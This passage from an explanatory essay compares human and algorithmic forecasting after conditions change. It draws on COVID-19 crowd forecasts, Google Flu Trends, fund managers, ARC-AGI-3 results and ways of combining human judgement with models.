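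The way people set up some of the software also put it at a disadvantage. In one company, forecasters never fitted their statistical methods to data more than three years old, because they believed the trends had been different then, and they fitted some methods to only the last six months. Discarding old data can be right after a change, but Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that anyone had tested whether the trends had changed.

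### The second wave of COVID-19

During the pandemic, people and models forecast a real change as it happened. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths for 21 weeks from October 2020. Volunteers entered a forecast and a range of uncertainty on a website, and the researchers averaged these into a crowd forecast. They compared it with two models of their own and with the Hub ensemble, the median forecast of about five models from other teams.

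The models received new data every week, so they could update. Both the models and the volunteers could use any data available by Monday night, but the volunteers could also consider news that the models could not use. The comparison therefore meets the conditions for feedback and updating but not the one for information.

The scores below are for forecasts two weeks ahead. They extend average error to forecasts that give a range. The table divides each score by the Hub ensemble's score, so a figure below 1 is better than the ensemble.

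| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |
| Hub ensemble | 1 | 1 |

In early November, cases in Germany began to fall. Every method missed the turn and forecast too many cases. The renewal model was furthest off. It estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed this number would stay the same, so it continued the earlier exponential growth. The crowd adapted fastest and the Hub ensemble slowest. The crowd also adapted fastest to the November turn in Poland.

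Bosse and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing criteria that applied from 11 November. If so, this was a broken-leg case. The crowd's faster recovery is good evidence that such knowledge helps, but it doesn't show that people would have adapted faster from the case numbers alone.

The models did better on deaths, which depend largely on cases that have already happened. Suppose that 2% of reported cases die, with a quarter of those deaths coming after two weeks, half after three and a quarter after four. If weekly cases were 10,000 four weeks ago, then 20,000, then 40,000, this week's deaths should be 0.02 × (2,500 + 10,000 + 10,000) = 450. A program does this sum easily, but a person judging from a chart of rising cases may be far off. The convolution model used this kind of calculation and did slightly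 better than the crowd when forecasting two weeks ahead. The renewal model, which forecast deaths from earlier deaths alone, did worst.

The volunteers were also much too confident. The ranges that should have contained 90% of case counts contained 55% two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead, so people can evidently follow a change better than a model and still underestimate their uncertainty.

The study has several limitations. Only 32 people took part, typically six per forecast, and the only two who contributed every week were study authors. The crowd forecast averaged several people's predictions, whereas the renewal and convolution models were single models, and averaging tends to improve accuracy. The Hub ensemble is a fairer comparison because it is also an average, but it was not purely algorithmic, since the teams behind it could use their own judgement to revise their models. A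 few very large errors also strongly affected the average scores, so the crowd's 11% advantage on cases comes partly from a small number of weeks.

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up from May to August 2021, the crowd forecast both cases and deaths about as well as the European Hub ensemble, though the results depended on details of the scoring. The earlier pattern, in which people did better on cases and models on deaths, did not clearly recur.

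Bosse and colleagues also describe earlier work by Farrow and colleagues, in which people could outperform models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease then largely unknown in the Americas. People had the advantage on the familiar disease, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the stable-world claim. Two diseases are too few to establish a general rule, but human forecasters may rely on knowledge from past seasons even when they seem to be coping with something new.

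### Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms, Google Flu Trends and a simple rule, and included no human forecasters. The rule predicted that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits would equal the share in the latest official weekly report. The rule comes from psychology, where researchers have long observed that people rely on recent experience when conditions change.

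From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's program by 0.38. Those figures are based on the final official reports, which the health authorities had later revised. With the reports as first published, for the weeks where these exist, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule's average error was therefore 47% lower than the program's with the revised reports and 36% lower with the originals.

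This comparison breaks two of the conditions for fairness. The rule received a new official figure every week, while Google's program worked from searches and kept each version of its formula until engineers replaced it. But the program was faster. The rule can't forecast a given week until that Friday, when the previous week's report comes out. On Monday, the latest report is still the one for the week before last. *Bring back Google Flu Trends* defends the program on the grounds that searches are available in real time and official estimates are not.

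Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute their rule's success to its simplicity. In a reply, *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Castle doubts this and asks whether the rule succeeded because it is adaptable. Two results in the original paper support her doubt. A regression on the same latest figure, with its two parameters re-estimated every week, was as accurate as the rule. And a rule that repeats the figure from the same time last year, instead of the latest one, is just as simple because it also uses a single number, but it missed by 0.73 points, almost twice as much as Google's program.

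Simple methods have a good record more generally. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting models had 27% larger errors on average than simple ones. They also cite a series of forecasting competitions, run by Spyros Makridakis over thousands of time series, that had similar results. In another example they describe, managers at an airline and a clothing company predicted that customers would buy again if they had bought something in the last nine months. This rule was wrong about 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a statistical model was wrong about 27% and 25%. The rule and the model tied at an online music shop. The nine-month limit was fixed, but the rule's input stayed current because it used each customer's latest purchase.

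Using only the latest figure made the flu rule accurate, but relying on recent figures seems to have hurt people's performance in O'Connor and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because the series differed. Flu rises and falls over many weeks, so last week's figure is a good guide to this week's. When a series varies randomly around a steady average, the latest figure is little help in predicting the next. Whether a person who always trusts the latest figure seems adaptable or gullible therefore depends on the series.

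### Investment funds in recessions

Managers of discretionary funds pick investments by their own judgement, while quantitative funds use a program that follows rules. Simona Abis studied American equity mutual funds from 2000 to 2017 and, according to a CFA Institute summary, found that quantitative funds did better than discretionary funds except during recessions, when discretionary funds did better.

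This is consistent with people coping better with change, but other explanations fit equally well. The finding depends on the only two recessions the United States had in those years. Investment returns also depend on how much risk a fund takes, and a manager who holds more cash will lose less in a falling market whether or not she understood what was happening. No one knows what information each manager had. Quantitative funds also have people who can rewrite their programs.

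*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds from 1996 to 2014 and, according to the CFA Institute, found very little difference between their managers, especially in equities. Three of the paper's four authors held positions at Man Group, an investment firm, though a finding of near equality does not obviously favour either kind of fund. The comparison averages calm and turbulent years together, so it can hide a difference in how the funds respond to change.

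### Current AI systems in unfamiliar environments

The algorithms in all these comparisons were each built for one job. General-purpose AI systems can read the news and try things out, which removes part of the advantage people had in the pandemic. The ARC Prize Foundation tests such systems on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons.

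On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with other software that included OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context. Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to depend on how the software handles what the model has already seen. The test is no longer strong evidence that people are far better than AI at working out new rules, as it would have been six months earlier.

But ARC-AGI-3 tests unfamiliar environments rather than familiar ones that have changed, so players have no old rules to unlearn. Success on it therefore doesn't rule out the failure seen in the calendar agents, which did worse with outdated experience than with none.

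### Working with an algorithm that may be out of date

Most people who use an algorithm's forecasts at work have to decide when to stop trusting them. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a series of company studies in which Brian Mathews and Adamantios Diamantopoulos found that forecasters were more likely to adjust the statistical forecasts that would otherwise have had the largest errors. People can evidently tell, to some extent, when a forecast is about to fail. But Petropoulos and colleagues also cite considerable evidence that forecasters often adjust fairly accurate forecasts without any particular knowledge to justify it. In a company that changes 91% of its forecasts, an adjustment is little evidence that anyone has noticed a problem.

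People can notice that a forecasting program has become less accurate without knowing how to fix it. Google's engineers updated their flu program in 2009 after it missed the swine flu, but its average error afterwards was still 0.38 points. They updated it twice more before Google closed it in 2015. One likely cause of the errors was that people searched for flu out of curiosity after seeing it in the news, and adding search terms could make this problem worse.

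A user also has to know which of the algorithm's answers to reject. After the town's main employer got into trouble, the lender's formula was right on 500 of 1,000 applications. A loan officer who no longer trusts the formula and reverses a random half of its decisions is still right on 500. A second officer who reverses only the 500 decisions where the applicant's debts suggest the opposite answer is right on 800. Both officers override the formula equally often, so a study that measures only how much people rely on an algorithm would not show the difference between them. Before the change, the second officer's habit would have reduced the number of right answers from 950 to 800.

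When people know about a coming change, it helps to put that knowledge into the model instead of correcting its output. *Exponential smoothing*, a common method in business software, is in its simplest form the delta rule. Suppose it forecasts sales of 100 a month with a learning rate of 0.2, and the manager knows that a new shop will raise sales to 150 from June. If she only overwrites the June forecast, the program's own estimate rises from 100 to 110 after June's sales and to 118 after July's, so she has to add 40 in July and 32 in August. The program's large errors may also set off an alarm about a change she had planned. *Level-adjusted exponential smoothing for modeling planned discontinuities* (1999) proposes a way to include such adjustments in the model. The manager would raise the program's estimate to 150 once, and later forecasts would start from there.

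People and models can also make separate forecasts that are then averaged. In Germany and Poland, adding the crowd and the renewal model to the Hub ensemble reduced its error on cases two weeks ahead by about 10%, making the ensemble roughly as good as the crowd alone. For deaths, adding them made the ensemble 1% worse at two weeks and 5% worse at four.

Adding a forecast to a group can make the combined forecast more accurate, even if the new forecast is less accurate than the group's. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three models predict 80, 90 and 95, so the median is 90. A fourth model that predicts 130 has the largest error, but it moves the median to 92.5. Similarly, the convolution model was less accurate than the Hub ensemble on deaths, but adding it would have made the ensemble more accurate. A company deciding whether to keep a human forecaster alongside its program should therefore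 consider whether the two make different mistakes, as well as which makes fewer.

In the British follow-up, some volunteers instead forecast how many people each infected person would go on to infect, and a program calculated the resulting cases and deaths. The volunteers had to judge how a lockdown would change behaviour, while the program accounted for the delays between infections and the resulting cases and deaths. This method did about as well as direct human forecasts on cases but worse on deaths, even though the program should have helped most with deaths.
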